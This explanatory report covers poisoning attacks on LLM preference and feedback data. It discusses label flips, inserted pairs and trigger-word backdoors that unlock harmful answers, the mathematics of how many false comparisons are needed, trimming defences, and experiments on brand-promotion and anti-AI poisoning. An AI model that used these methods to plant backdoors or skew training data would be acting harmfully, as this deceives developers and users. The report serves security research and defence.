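# Poisoning of preference and feedback data by outsiders with limited knowledge: what it costs and whether it can be detected

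## How feedback becomes training data and where outsiders can reach it

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from text that developers gather from the web and elsewhere, but how it answers questions depends heavily on a later phase called post-training. In this phase, developers show the model examples of good answers and then reward it for answers that people or other programs rate highly. Some of those ratings come from people the developer has never met, such as customers who press a thumbs-up button, visitors to a website that compares chatbots, workers at a labelling contractor, and people who upload datasets.

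People who give feedback can lie. Security researchers call the result data poisoning, which NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines as an attack "in which an adversary controls part of the training data". The attacker considered here is an outsider who has no inside access to the developer's model, data store or training code, and can act only as a user, voter, annotator or data contributor. Whether such a person can achieve anything depends first on which judgements developers collect, what they do with them, and how much of each record the outsider writes.

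### From one heart to the model's weights

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole path from feedback to training data at Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a response and pick a heart. About 0.1% of the model's messages get one. A heart, like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, is a user rating, meaning a single judgement on one response.

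The researchers built a dataset of one million records from this traffic. Each record holds up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the response, and a label of one if the response received a heart and zero if it didn't. Because hearts are rare, the researchers oversampled them until they made up 10% of the set. They then trained a small Llama 3 model to predict the probability that a response would receive a heart. This is a reward model, which developers train on human judgements to score responses, and they use its scores to guide the chatbot's training.

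Users take no direct part in the next stage. The team generated four responses to each prompt with a larger Llama 3 model, kept the best-scoring one and trained the model towards it, for about 10,000 steps. The scoring gave the helpfulness reward model a weight of 0.7, the safety model 0.3, and the heart model 0.1 in one run and 0.3 in another. A penalty kept the chatbot from drifting too far from its starting point. In a live test, the version with a heart weight of 0.3 received 28% more hearts than a version trained without the heart score.

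Optimizing heavily for hearts also led the model to end its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Han and colleagues had noticed that users often give a heart as they close a conversation, so the reward model probably came to associate farewells with hearts, and the chatbot then learned to say farewell. No attacker was involved, and nobody meant to teach the chatbot this habit. A poisoner hopes to use the same process, in which a pattern in user feedback shapes the reward model and then the chatbot's behaviour.

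The oversampling also raises the weight of a heart roughly a hundredfold relative to a response without one. A thousand dishonest hearts in a dataset like Meta's would make up 0.1% of all records but 1% of the hearts.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry formula

A heart does not show what the user would have liked better, so developers also collect preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one marked as preferred. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta gathers them for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators see the character's description, the conversation so far and alternative replies, and rank the replies by how engaging they are.

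To get from rankings to scores, developers usually rely on a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the version that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents, every item has a hidden strength, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If we write each strength as *e* raised to the power of a score *s*, this becomes

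P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

which is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Suppose response A has a score of 2 and response B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so we should expect 73 judges in 100 to prefer A. Scores of 7 and 6 would give the same answer, because only the gap counts. A gap of zero means a coin toss, and a gap of 3 means about 95 in 100.

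Training works backwards from the recorded choices to the scores, adjusting the reward model until those choices are as probable as possible. If 73 of 100 judges chose A, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 1. If somebody reverses 23 of the choices for A, the count becomes 50 to 50 and the gap falls to zero.

Real preference data seldom has a hundred votes on the same two responses. The reward model scores text that no annotator has seen by generalising from the labels it has, so a judgement about one pair also shifts the scores of similar responses to similar prompts. This lets developers train a reward model with a limited number of honest labels, but it also means that a false label can affect the scores of responses outside its own pair.

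The formula only approximates people's preferences. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of the mathematics, it assumes that preferences depend only on the difference in scores and that they are transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will very probably prefer A to C. Both assumptions fail in practice. Honest preference data therefore contains contradictions, and a label that contradicts other labels is not suspicious for that reason alone.

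Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on preference pairs. As *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the developer keeps a frozen copy of the starting model and scores each response by how much more probable the model being trained makes it than the frozen copy does, on a logarithmic scale. Those scores go into the Bradley-Terry formula, and training widens the gap between the preferred response's score and the rejected one's.

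KTO, or Kahneman-Tversky optimization, works similarly but uses single ratings. The version used in the experiments in *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) makes the same comparison with a frozen copy and subtracts a baseline for how far the model has moved overall. A thumbs-up then pushes the response's probability above that baseline, and a thumbs-down pushes it below.

Under DPO or KTO, an outsider's false record directly affects the chatbot's weights. If training uses a reward model, the record must first change that model's scores, and the chatbot must then produce the kind of response whose score has changed before training can reinforce it.

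Ratings can also have a weaker influence on training. Nie and colleagues tried five user signals, including hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and found them noisy even after extensive filtering. They ended up using only two, the predicted chance of a thumbs-up and the predicted chance that the user continues the conversation, and only to help select responses for fine-tuning. The main reward came from annotators' preferences. Two teams at the same company therefore used very similar buttons quite differently, and users had no way of telling how their ratings would be used.

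### Five ways in

The table lists the routes open to outsiders, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Route | What the person writes | What the person cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Rating a response | One mark, such as thumbs up or down | Whether the developer uses the rating, and with what weight |
| Choosing the prompt and rating the response | The prompt and the mark; the model writes the response | The same, plus the ordinary ratings that will surround it |
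| Voting on a public comparison site | Usually the prompt, and a choice between two responses | Usually which models are competing; who will train on the votes |
| Working as a paid annotator | Choices between responses, answers to set questions, sometimes rewritten responses | Most other annotators' work, later filtering, the model's weights |
| Contributing a dataset | Prompts, both responses and the label | Who downloads it, what they mix it with, how they train |

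The developers' own help pages are the best evidence of what they collect through the first two routes. As of mid-2026, OpenAI says in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it may train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. If a user who has opted out rates a response with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user of a consumer version of Claude gives a thumbs rating, the company stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and may use the feedback in training.

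A thumbs-up or thumbs-down can therefore add a conversation to the data store, half of which the user wrote. Both pages use the word "may", though, and neither gives the fraction of rated conversations that end up in a training run. Anthropic also separates the feedback from the user's ID before using it, which protects privacy and presumably means that any limit on ratings per account has to be applied before the separation.

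Business accounts give outsiders fewer ways to reach the training data. OpenAI does not train on data from these accounts by default, but organisations that use its API can opt in to sharing feedback and other data. Anthropic may train on chats that commercial users submit through the feedback button.

The second route gives an attacker more control than the first because the attacker chooses the prompt. In the setting of Hilel and colleagues, the attacker chooses the prompt and the rating, while the model always writes the response. The attacker can still influence the response, since a prompt can ask for almost anything. For example, it can ask the model to choose between a true statement and a false one, and the attacker can then reward the false one when it appears.

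Some data is filtered out later in the pipeline. Meta's character product produces too many conversations to train on, so Nie and colleagues filter them for safety and privacy, prune very similar prompts, and cap any single character at 3% of the sample. They designed this process for balance, not security, but an attacker who sent the same prompt a thousand times would probably still lose most of the copies when similar prompts were pruned, and would never find out.

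A vote on a comparison site is closer to a finished preference pair, since the site shows two answers side by side and records the voter's choice. Votes can also become training data without anyone having planned it. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) used for their experiments in *Best-of-Venom*, contains about 349,000 training pairs that its makers derived from the up-votes and down-votes Reddit users cast when judging comments on the forum.

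Paid annotators know more than users do, because they work from the developer's instructions. They can also put more into the data. Meta's annotators answer structured questions, rank responses and rewrite poor ones, and some hold live conversations with the AI character and judge it turn by turn. But an annotator's work gets more scrutiny than a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For decisions about when a character should send a picture, Nie and colleagues had several reviewers look at each item and kept only the items on which they largely agreed, which would block most of what a single malicious annotator could do. They describe that rule only for image generation.

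The dataset contributor has the most freedom. In the scenario Baumgärtner and colleagues describe, the attacker adds whole preference pairs to a public dataset that developers download, but has no control over how they train on it. Because the dataset is public, the attacker can also read the existing pairs and write new ones that resemble them.

Security researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the target system. In NIST's classification, white-box attackers know everything, including the model's weights, black-box attackers know very little, and gray-box attackers fall in between. An outsider is at or near the black-box end. Attackers commonly compensate for not seeing the target model by training or borrowing a substitute and testing the attack on it first.

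### Label flips, inserted pairs and backdoors

The simplest poisoning is a label flip, which reverses the response marked as preferred and leaves the text unchanged. An annotator or voter can do this just by choosing the worse answer. An inserted pair goes further: the attacker writes the prompt, both responses and the label. (In practice attackers often borrow the prompt, and sometimes one of the responses, from existing data.)

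Either method can serve a broad aim, such as making the model worse in general or friendlier to one brand. It can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen word or pattern, called the trigger. Ordinary testing will tend to miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally on every other prompt. Planting a new trigger requires some control over training prompts. Someone who only labels other people's prompts would have to use words that already occur in them.

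Published papers use these terms more loosely than we define them here. Sanderson and colleagues call their attack label flipping, but their attacker both flips labels and adds a trigger phrase to the prompts. The attacker also replaces examples inside the developer's dataset, which most outsiders could not do.

The size of an attack can be measured by its poison count, the number of poisoned examples, or by its poison share, the fraction of the whole training set that is poisoned. Baumgärtner and colleagues added 3,500 poisoned pairs to the Reddit dataset, a share of 1%, and 2,000 to a smaller dataset from Anthropic, a share of 4.6%. The first attack is more work for someone who has to write the pairs, but a developer inspecting random samples would find the second one sooner.

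The percentage of poisoned data also depends on which total the researchers use. In the same Reddit experiment, 2,000 of the attacker's responses went into the fine-tuning data as well, where they made up 5.1%. Sanderson and colleagues report poison in their fine-tuning stage as a percentage of only the 4,500 examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests, so their "2%" is 90 examples, or under 0.4% of the full 24,500.

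Attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which the trained system does what the attacker wanted, but teams measure it differently. Hilel and colleagues count multiple-choice questions on which the model gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one. Sanderson and colleagues read the model's answers to harmful requests and count how often it complies. A rate of 60% on one of these measures is therefore little help in estimating the rate on the other.

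### Prompt injection, disagreement and carelessness

Poisoning differs from prompt injection, though people often confuse them. In a prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in text the model reads while it is working, such as a message or a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from someone it should obey. NIST distinguishes the two by the capability they require, which is control of training data for poisoning and access to a running model or the documents it consults for injection. An injection affects one conversation and leaves the weights unchanged, so the next user who asks the same question without the planted text gets a normal answer. A successful poisoning changes the weights and therefore the answers everyone gets. The prompt-and-rate route can look like injection because the attacker types odd instructions into a chat, but the attacker does so only to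 produce a record to rate.

Poisoning is harder to separate from sincere judgement. Users rarely reward a refusal, even a correct one, and Han and colleagues found that their heart model therefore scored valid refusals lower. They tried filtering out such examples, saw little improvement, and left them in, relying on the safety reward to compensate. An attacker who wanted a more compliant chatbot would submit the same ratings, so a single record can't show whether a rating is sincere or malicious. The two differ only in intention and perhaps in the pattern across many records.

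Careless labelling does less harm than deliberate poisoning. In the earlier example, responses A and B had a gap of 1, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that judges will prefer A 73% of the time. If one judge in ten presses the wrong button at random, that share falls to about 68% and the fitted gap shrinks to roughly 0.8, but A still ranks higher. Random errors blur every comparison a little, and they reverse the order only when they exceed half of all judgements. An attacker can put the same number of false labels on one narrow topic, where they may outnumber the honest ones, and leave the rest of the data untouched. A dataset's robustness to noise is therefore weak evidence of its robustness to poisoning.

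### Which training depends on outside judgements

User feedback is only part of what current chatbots are trained on. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's post-training as fine-tuning on ideal responses, written by humans or existing models, followed by reinforcement learning on a mixture of reward signals. These signals reflect whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. An update in April 2025 added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users to the mixture.

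Outsiders have the least access to feedback based on correctness. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, or a program must pass a set of tests, a simple rule can check the model's output without human preferences. Sanderson and colleagues point out that this kind of training uses no preference labels, so outsiders have none to poison. Nie and colleagues contrast assistants built for useful work, which have checkable rewards, with entertaining conversation, which has no answer key and must rely on human taste.

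Sanderson and colleagues make their point about GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that samples several answers to one prompt and rewards each relative to the others. But the protection comes from the rule-based check rather than from GRPO itself. Meta's character models also use a variant of GRPO, but their scores come from a reward model trained on annotators' preference pairs.

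Checked rewards do not protect the rest of the pipeline either. Someone still has to supply the problems and answer keys, and poison can also enter through the fine-tuning examples used before reinforcement learning or the web text used before those. NIST notes that an attacker can sometimes buy a lapsed domain that a published dataset still links to and change what it serves. Sanderson and colleagues also cite work showing that GRPO itself can be poisoned in a decentralised set-up where untrusted computers generate the model's answers.

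Outsiders' feedback can also help decide which model is released, even if it never enters a training set. Before deciding on a launch, OpenAI tests candidate models on a small group of users and reviews their thumbs ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers and their patterns of use. Meta tests its character models in a similar way, typically giving the new and old models 10% of traffic each and comparing engagement over a week.

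## Mathematical results on how many false comparisons are needed

Suppose 1,000 people compare responses A and B honestly, and 700 prefer A while 300 prefer B. An attacker who wants the reward model to score the two equally can do so by adding 400 false votes for B, a poison share of 29% of the new total of 1,400. If only ten people have compared the responses and seven prefer A, four false votes are enough, and the poison share is still 29%.

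Someone who can reverse existing votes needs half as many, because each flip takes a vote from A and gives one to B. Flipping 200 votes leaves 500 on each side. Going past a tie takes more false votes. To make B the favourite in 70% of the recorded votes, the attacker must add about 1,333 to the original 1,000, so most of the recorded votes are then false.

In this simple model, the number of false comparisons an attacker needs depends on how many honest comparisons cover the same subject. A developer with ten million comparisons may have only ten about a particular small company, and the rest do not increase the number of false comparisons needed for that company.

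A real reward model differs from this because it generalises. It represents each response by a list of numbers, called features, and learns how much weight to put on each one. Honest comparisons about other companies may lead it to give empty boasts lower scores, and four votes for a boastful answer would then no longer be enough. False votes can affect scores on other subjects in the same way. To work out how many false comparisons are needed, we therefore have to know how far and in what direction each comparison changes the weights. Theorists have calculated this for models much simpler than a chatbot.

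### The smallest dataset that produces a chosen policy

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who adds whole preference pairs to an honest dataset. The attacker wants training on the combined data to yield a policy within a set distance of a target policy, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each response to each prompt. The problem is to find the smallest number of added pairs that achieves this.

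The researchers analyse both DPO and training with a reward model. They assume the reward model's score is a weighted sum of features. For DPO, they assume a log-linear policy, in which a response's probability is proportional to *e* raised to such a sum. Training adjusts only the weights, and a penalty of strength λ discourages large changes to them.

The number of pairs depends on how much a single pair can contribute. Suppose that, under the attacker's target weights, the falsely preferred response leads the other by a score gap of *x*. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the model a chance of 1 / (1 + e^x) of getting this comparison wrong, and training pulls on the weights in proportion to that chance. The pull towards the target is therefore

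x / (1 + e^x)

A pair has little effect on training when *x* is near zero, because the two responses hardly differ in the respect the attacker cares about. It also has little effect when *x* is large, because the model already ranks the responses as the label does. The expression peaks at about 0.28, when *x* is about 1.28. To estimate how many pairs are needed, the attacker measures how strongly the honest data and the penalty push the model away from the target, and divides the result by 0.28.

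Nika and colleagues construct their attack from many copies of one efficient comparison. These copies would be easy to spot, and the pruning of similar prompts that Nie and colleagues describe at Meta would probably remove most of them. The theorem concerns the number of pairs and does not account for the risk of detection.

With no honest data, the number of pairs needed under DPO is roughly λ / 0.28 times the squared distance between the target model's weights and the starting model's, minus an allowance for the attacker's tolerance. If λ is 1, the distance is 10 and the tolerance is negligible, the attacker needs about 360 pairs, and doubling the distance quadruples that number.

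The upper bounds give a number of false comparisons that is always enough. When the data also contains honest comparisons, these bounds grow in proportion to the number of honest ones. For reward models, they also depend on how the chatbot is trained. If training maximizes the reward with no penalty, the bound rises with the number of possible prompts and responses. If a penalty keeps the chatbot near its starting point, the bound depends on the penalty's strength and on how far the target is from that starting point.

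The lower bound for DPO, below which no attack can succeed, instead falls as honest comparisons are added, because those comparisons might already favour the attacker's target. It equals the no-data figure minus the number of honest comparisons. In the example, 1,000 honest comparisons would give a bound of 360 − 1,000 = −640, which rules nothing out. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) cites this work as showing that the number of pairs an attacker needs grows linearly with the original dataset. That overstates the result, since only the upper bounds grow.

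Nika and colleagues also find that DPO becomes harder to attack, relative to training with a reward model, the further the target is from the starting model. This comparison relies on the same lower bound, so it is informative only when the target is far from the starting model or the honest dataset is small.

### What one flipped label does to DPO

Yang and colleagues study an attacker who can only flip labels in an existing dataset, and assume a log-linear policy. Their analysis depends on a property of the gradient, which lists how quickly the training error rises as each weight increases. Training moves the weights against the gradient and settles where the gradients of all the examples and the penalty sum to zero.

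Take one preference pair, and let *d* be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. Let *p* be the probability that the model being trained currently gives to the recorded choice. DPO also has a setting, β, which scales the scores before they go into the Bradley-Terry formula. The training error is −log *p*, and differentiating it gives a gradient of

−β (1 − p) d

If the attacker flips the label, *d* changes sign and the probability of the recorded choice becomes 1 − *p*, so the gradient becomes

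+β p d

Subtracting the first gradient from the second gives β*pd* + β(1 − *p*)*d*, which equals β*d*. The current weights entered only through *p*, which has cancelled, so the shift is the same at every stage of training. If the model is 90% confident in the honest label, the flip changes the gradient from −0.1β*d* to +0.9β*d*. At 50% confidence, it changes from −0.5β*d* to +0.5β*d*.

This agrees with the vote counts above. Let β be 1, ignore the penalty, and suppose A and B differ by one unit of a single feature. At a tie, *p* is one half for every vote, so the 700 votes for A pull with a strength of 350 and the 300 votes for B with a strength of 150, a difference of 200. Each flip reduces this difference by 1, so the attacker needs 200 flips. Each added vote for B reduces it by only one half, so the attacker would need to add 400.

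### Choosing which labels to flip

With many features, the attacker has to shift the gradient in the right direction as well as by the right amount. The attacker picks target weights and computes the total gradient of the honest data at those weights. This gradient is normally not zero, because training on honest data converges to different weights. To make training converge to the target, the attacker needs flips whose shifts sum to exactly the negative of that gradient.

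Each shift is a vector with a known length and direction, and the attacker can use each one once or not at all. Sparse approximation is the task of building a given vector from as few members of a fixed list as possible. The list is fixed here only because *p* cancelled. Otherwise the shifts would change as training moved the weights, and the attacker couldn't add them up in advance.

Deciding whether any combination works is still NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. Yang and colleagues offer two shortcuts. One repeatedly picks the arrow that best matches what remains to be cancelled. The other uses lattice mathematics and becomes slow as the dataset grows. An approximate answer can be good enough, because the trained weights end up close to the target if only a small gradient remains there. The distance is at most the size of that gradient divided by a measure of how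 sharply the training error curves.

The same reasoning gives a minimum number of flips. The researchers assume that no response's feature list has a length above 1, so two responses differ by at most 2 and a flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β. If the honest gradient at the target has length *G*, an exact attack needs at least

G / (2β) flips

For a *G* of 100 and a β of 0.1, that is 500. In the voting example it gives 100, half the true number, because it allows for responses that differ twice as much as A and B do.

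*G* sums the gradients of the honest comparisons, so it tends to grow with the amount of honest data that opposes the target. For a fixed *G*, the attack needs more flips when β is smaller. A developer can't rely on a small β as a defence, though, because the honest comparisons' gradients also contain β, so changing β changes *G* too.

### Certificates that an attack is impossible

A minimum based on length alone assumes all the arrows could point the same way. Laid end to end, 100 parallel arrows of length 1 reach a distance of 100, but 100 arrows of the same length at right angles to each other reach only 10. Yang and colleagues use this to prove that some attacks are impossible within a given number of flips.

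One of their two tests uses the dataset's coherence, which is 0 if all the arrows are at right angles and 1 if any two lie along the same line. For *K* flips of length at most *B* and a coherence of μ, the combined shift can be no longer than

B √(K + μ K (K − 1))

In a random sample of 401 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences data, the coherence was 0.81, which limits the combined shift from 100 flips of length 1 to about 90. In a sample of the same size that the researchers selected for low coherence, it was 0.26, which lowers the limit to about 52. The other test limits the combined shift to the square root of *K*, multiplied by the most that the whole list of arrows can stretch in any one direction.

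If *G* exceeds either limit, no choice of *K* flips can make training settle exactly at the target. If *G* is within both limits, an attack may still be impossible, because the limits are loose.

Each of these certificates covers only one target setting of the model's weights. A vast number of settings could make a chatbot favour one brand, so ruling out one of them gives a developer little assurance. The developer would also need the gradient of the honest data, which someone who suspects that the labels already contain flips can't compute exactly.

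### A test on Reddit comments

The researchers tried their methods on the Stanford Human Preferences data. They used DistilBERT, a small language model, to turn each comment and its context into 768 features, and trained a log-linear policy on 20,000 pairs with β = 1. They then drew small sets of pairs from this data, picked some labels in each set at random, and used the sum of the corresponding arrows as the target. This guaranteed that every problem had a solution, and they tested whether the methods could find it.

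With seven flips hidden among 50 pairs, both methods recovered exactly those seven. The one-at-a-time method took about 0.14 milliseconds and the lattice method about 0.7 seconds. The policy retrained on the flipped labels differed from the honestly trained one by 0.224, measured by adding up differences in probability. In the Stanford runs, the policies trained on the recovered flips were about 0.012 from the target policy. With ten flips among 401 pairs, the one-at-a-time method worked better on the low-coherence sample and made more wrong choices on the random sample.

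The trained policies stayed about equally close to the target even when a method picked many of the wrong labels. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the small training sets, in which different sets of flips can produce similar policies. The experiment did not target a harmful behaviour, and the model wrote no text. It shows that an attacker who can see everything can search for flips quickly, but it gives little idea of how many flips would change what a chatbot tells people.

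The theory doesn't fully carry over to a chatbot either. For a neural network, each flip still shifts the gradient by an exact amount, but that amount changes with the weights. Training could therefore end up somewhere other than the target even if an attacker chose flips that make the gradient zero there. With a linear reward model, the shift from each flip does stay fixed, but later training the chatbot on the rewards can magnify or dampen the effect.

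### Limiting the damage from any set of flips

A defender can also use the arrows. Flipping a label reverses its arrow but doesn't change the arrow's length, so a developer can measure the lengths without knowing which labels are false. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) proposes removing the *K* pairs with the longest arrows before training, where *K* is the largest number of flips the developer expects. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

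Their guarantee compares this training with ordinary DPO on the full, honest dataset. The results can differ because the deleted pairs, most of which may be honest, are missing, and because some of the remaining pairs may be flipped. In a dataset of *N* pairs, these flips can shift the average gradient by at most *K* / (*N* − *K*) times the length of the longest remaining arrow. The researchers add a limit on the effect of the deletions, then divide the total by the curvature of the training error to limit how far apart the two sets of weights can be at any point in training.

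Unlike the impossibility certificates, this guarantee applies to every set of up to *K* flips, whatever the attacker's target. It needs several assumptions:

- The policy is log-linear, and the features vary enough in every direction that training can move the weights.
- Training uses the whole dataset at every step, takes small steps and never strays beyond a fixed distance from the starting weights.
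- The developer's *K* is at least the true number of flips. If it is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the developer throws away honest data for nothing.

The guarantee can also be loose. In an example with 100,000 pairs and a *K* of 1,000, the 1,000 longest arrows average 1.5 and the next one has length 1. The remaining flips can shift the average gradient by about 0.01, and under the formula, the deletions can add up to 0.025, for a total of about 0.035. Without any defence, 1,000 flips could shift it by at most 0.015. The part of the guarantee that a defender can calculate in advance is therefore worse than the limit for ordinary DPO, and algebra shows that this is true for any set of lengths.

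Trimming can still be useful, and it helped in Yang and colleagues' experiments against an attacker who flipped the longest pairs. Deleting the pairs may do much less harm than the formula allows, but the exact amount depends on the honest labels, which the defender doesn't have. Yang and colleagues say that the theorem does not rank the methods. They also note that the curvature can be small, which weakens the limit on the weights. A stronger penalty raises the curvature but pulls the model away from what honest training would have produced.

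### What the attacker needs to know

If a fully informed attacker needs at least a certain number of false comparisons, an attacker with the same powers but less knowledge needs at least that many too. An attack that succeeds with full knowledge may fail, or need many more false comparisons, when the attacker has to guess.

| Result | What the attacker knows or can do | Could an outsider? |
|---|---|---|
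| Number of added pairs that is enough (Nika and colleagues) | Knows the honest data, features, starting model and training method; can write a pair with any chosen feature difference | Only in part. A contributor can read a public dataset, but not what the developer mixes with it. The features and starting model are available only if the developer uses published ones |
| Minimum number of added pairs for DPO (Nika and colleagues) | The same | No need; the minimum applies anyway, but it is empty when honest data is plentiful |
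| Method for choosing flips (Yang and colleagues) | Knows every pair and label, the features and the training settings; can flip any label | Hardly ever. An annotator sees and controls only the assigned pairs |
| Minimum number of flips and impossibility certificates (Yang and colleagues) | Can choose any set of flips, by any method | No need; both apply to less informed attackers too |
| Limit on damage after trimming (Yang and colleagues) | Can choose any set of up to *K* flips, even knowing the defence | No need; the limit applies to less informed attackers too |

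Outsiders are limited by their access as well as their knowledge. An annotator who labels 1% of the pairs can flip only those labels, and there may be no combination of flips that reaches the target. If the annotator must also guess the features, the chosen flips may push the model in an unintended direction. None of these theorems quantifies how much guessing reduces the attacker's success.

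## Experiments with attackers who can insert whole preference pairs

Since 2023, researchers have also tested poisoning on real language models by adding false preference pairs to a dataset, training a model on it and checking how the model behaves. The attacker in these experiments prepares the pairs in advance, usually by editing public data, and almost never uses the target model's weights.

### A secret word that unlocks harmful answers

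Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied a malicious annotator who writes harmful requests, ends each one with a secret word, and marks the more harmful of the model's two responses as preferred. If the attack works, the finished chatbot refuses harmful requests as usual but obeys any request that contains the word. This annotator has a little less power than someone who inserts whole pairs, because the model writes the responses.

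Collecting new annotations would have cost too much, so the researchers simulated the attack on about 42,500 conversations from Anthropic's public harmlessness data. They picked conversations at random, added the word to the prompts and swapped the labels. They then trained reward models and chatbots based on the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

Without poison, the smaller reward model scored the safer response higher in about 73% of test conversations, whether or not they contained the secret word. With 0.5% poison (212 conversations), this fell to 42.5% for conversations with the word, not far from the 50% expected by chance, while accuracy on conversations without the word was unchanged. With 5% poison, the figure for conversations with the word fell to 28%. This is almost a complete reversal, since a model that reversed all its original judgements would score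 about 27%.

The chatbot was harder to corrupt than the reward model. The researchers trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that makes a chatbot's responses more probable if the reward model scores them highly. They then gave each chatbot 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger word, and used an unpoisoned reward model to score the answers. The backdoor appeared only when 5% of the conversations, about 2,100, were poisoned, and it grew stronger at 10%. Both sizes of chatbot became vulnerable at about the same percentage of poisoned data.

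Rando and Tramèr called the process "surprisingly robust" because the attack needed about ten times as much poison to survive PPO as to damage the reward model. They suggest that training on human preferences has to tolerate many wrong labels, since annotators often disagree, and that this tolerance also weakens an attack. The attacker also can't control what the chatbot writes during PPO, and training can't reinforce a harmful answer that never appears. More poison makes the reward model more confident in its reversed judgement. It also puts the secret word into more of the PPO prompts, which gives the chatbot more chances to produce a harmful answer that training can reinforce.

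The 5% figure assumes, in the attacker's favour, that nobody checks the labels and that the developer uses the same prompts for the reward model and for PPO. With fresh prompts, the secret word would never come up during PPO, so the attack would probably fail.

An attack limited to one topic needed less poisoned data. When all the poisoned conversations were about murder, a 3% poisoning rate was enough to make the chatbot obey requests about murder, but the effect carried over only weakly to other harmful topics. The choice of secret word made little difference to the reward model, and even a single symbol worked.

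### Promoting a brand without a trigger

Baumgärtner and colleagues tested an attack without a trigger, meant to make the chatbot mention a particular company or group, such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or refugees, favourably or unfavourably, whatever the user asks about. They created the attacker's responses by having Google's PaLM 2 rewrite good responses from the public dataset to mention the target. This requires a copy of the dataset and access to a capable language model, but no access to the model under attack.

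For a favourable campaign, the poison contained three kinds of pair:

- a response that praised the target beat an ordinary response that annotators had rejected
- a response that praised the target beat one that criticised it
- an ordinary rejected response beat one that criticised the target

The pairs therefore taught the reward model to favour the name and to care about the tone in which it appeared.

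The researchers trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters and a chatbot with 11 billion, both from Google's FLAN-T5 family. They used best-of-N, a simpler method than PPO and similar to Meta's training on hearts. In each of three rounds, the chatbot learned to imitate the highest-scoring of 32 responses to each prompt.

When poison made up 1% of the Reddit pairs and 4.6% of the Anthropic pairs, the reward models on average scored the attacker's response higher than the good response it was based on in 90% of Reddit test pairs and 88% of Anthropic ones. Reward models trained without poison did so in 65% and 22%, respectively.

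The chatbot's behaviour varied more. The team tested 24 combinations of six targets, two tones and two datasets. They counted an attack as successful if mentions of the target in the intended tone rose from round to round and reached at least 10% of test prompts, and 18 attacks succeeded. Praise was easier to induce than criticism. In 10 of the 12 favourable attacks, the chatbot praised the target in at least 95% of its answers, but in five of the 12 unfavourable attacks, it criticised the target in 3% or less.

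A chatbot that praises Coca-Cola in almost every answer would be of little use to the company because users would notice at once. The researchers acknowledge that the attack can be too aggressive, but they did not test a version that mentions the target only where it is relevant.

Best-of-N can only choose among responses the chatbot already writes. The attack succeeded whenever the chatbot mentioned the target in the right tone in more than 5.3% of its responses before best-of-N began. If every prompt has that rate, a batch of 32 responses contains at least one such mention about 82% of the time, and a poisoned reward model will usually pick it. At a rate of 0.1%, about 3% of batches would contain one.

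The poisoned data also produced these early mentions. Like many developers, the researchers first trained the chatbot to imitate the preferred responses in the preference data (supervised fine-tuning), and these included the attacker's responses. An attacker who could poison only the reward model's data would probably need a target that the chatbot already mentions often. When an unpoisoned reward model chose among the poisoned chatbot's responses, it rarely picked one that mentioned the attacker's target until most of them did. Baumgärtner and colleagues therefore recommend taking the data for fine-tuning and for the reward model from different sources.

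### Preferring a response without writing it

In both of these attacks the reward model easily learned the false preference, but the chatbot changed only if it sometimes wrote the kind of response the attacker wanted. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* that a large gap can remain between the preference a chatbot learns and what it writes, even with DPO, which trains the chatbot directly on the attacker's text.

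Most of their paper, which appeared in October 2026, concerns attackers who offer developers a dataset that raises benchmark scores and also plants a backdoor. A side experiment tested this attack with DPO on Anthropic's preference data, with 10% of the pairs poisoned. The prompts in the poisoned pairs were about AI, and that topic served as the trigger. The preferred response expressed a negative view of AI that the user had not asked for, while the rejected one gave similar information without it.

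| Model | Prefers the attacker's response on poisoned training pairs, before and after DPO | Criticises AI on new prompts about it, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 6.5% → 98.7% | 1% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 1.3% → 99.6% | 1% → 7% |

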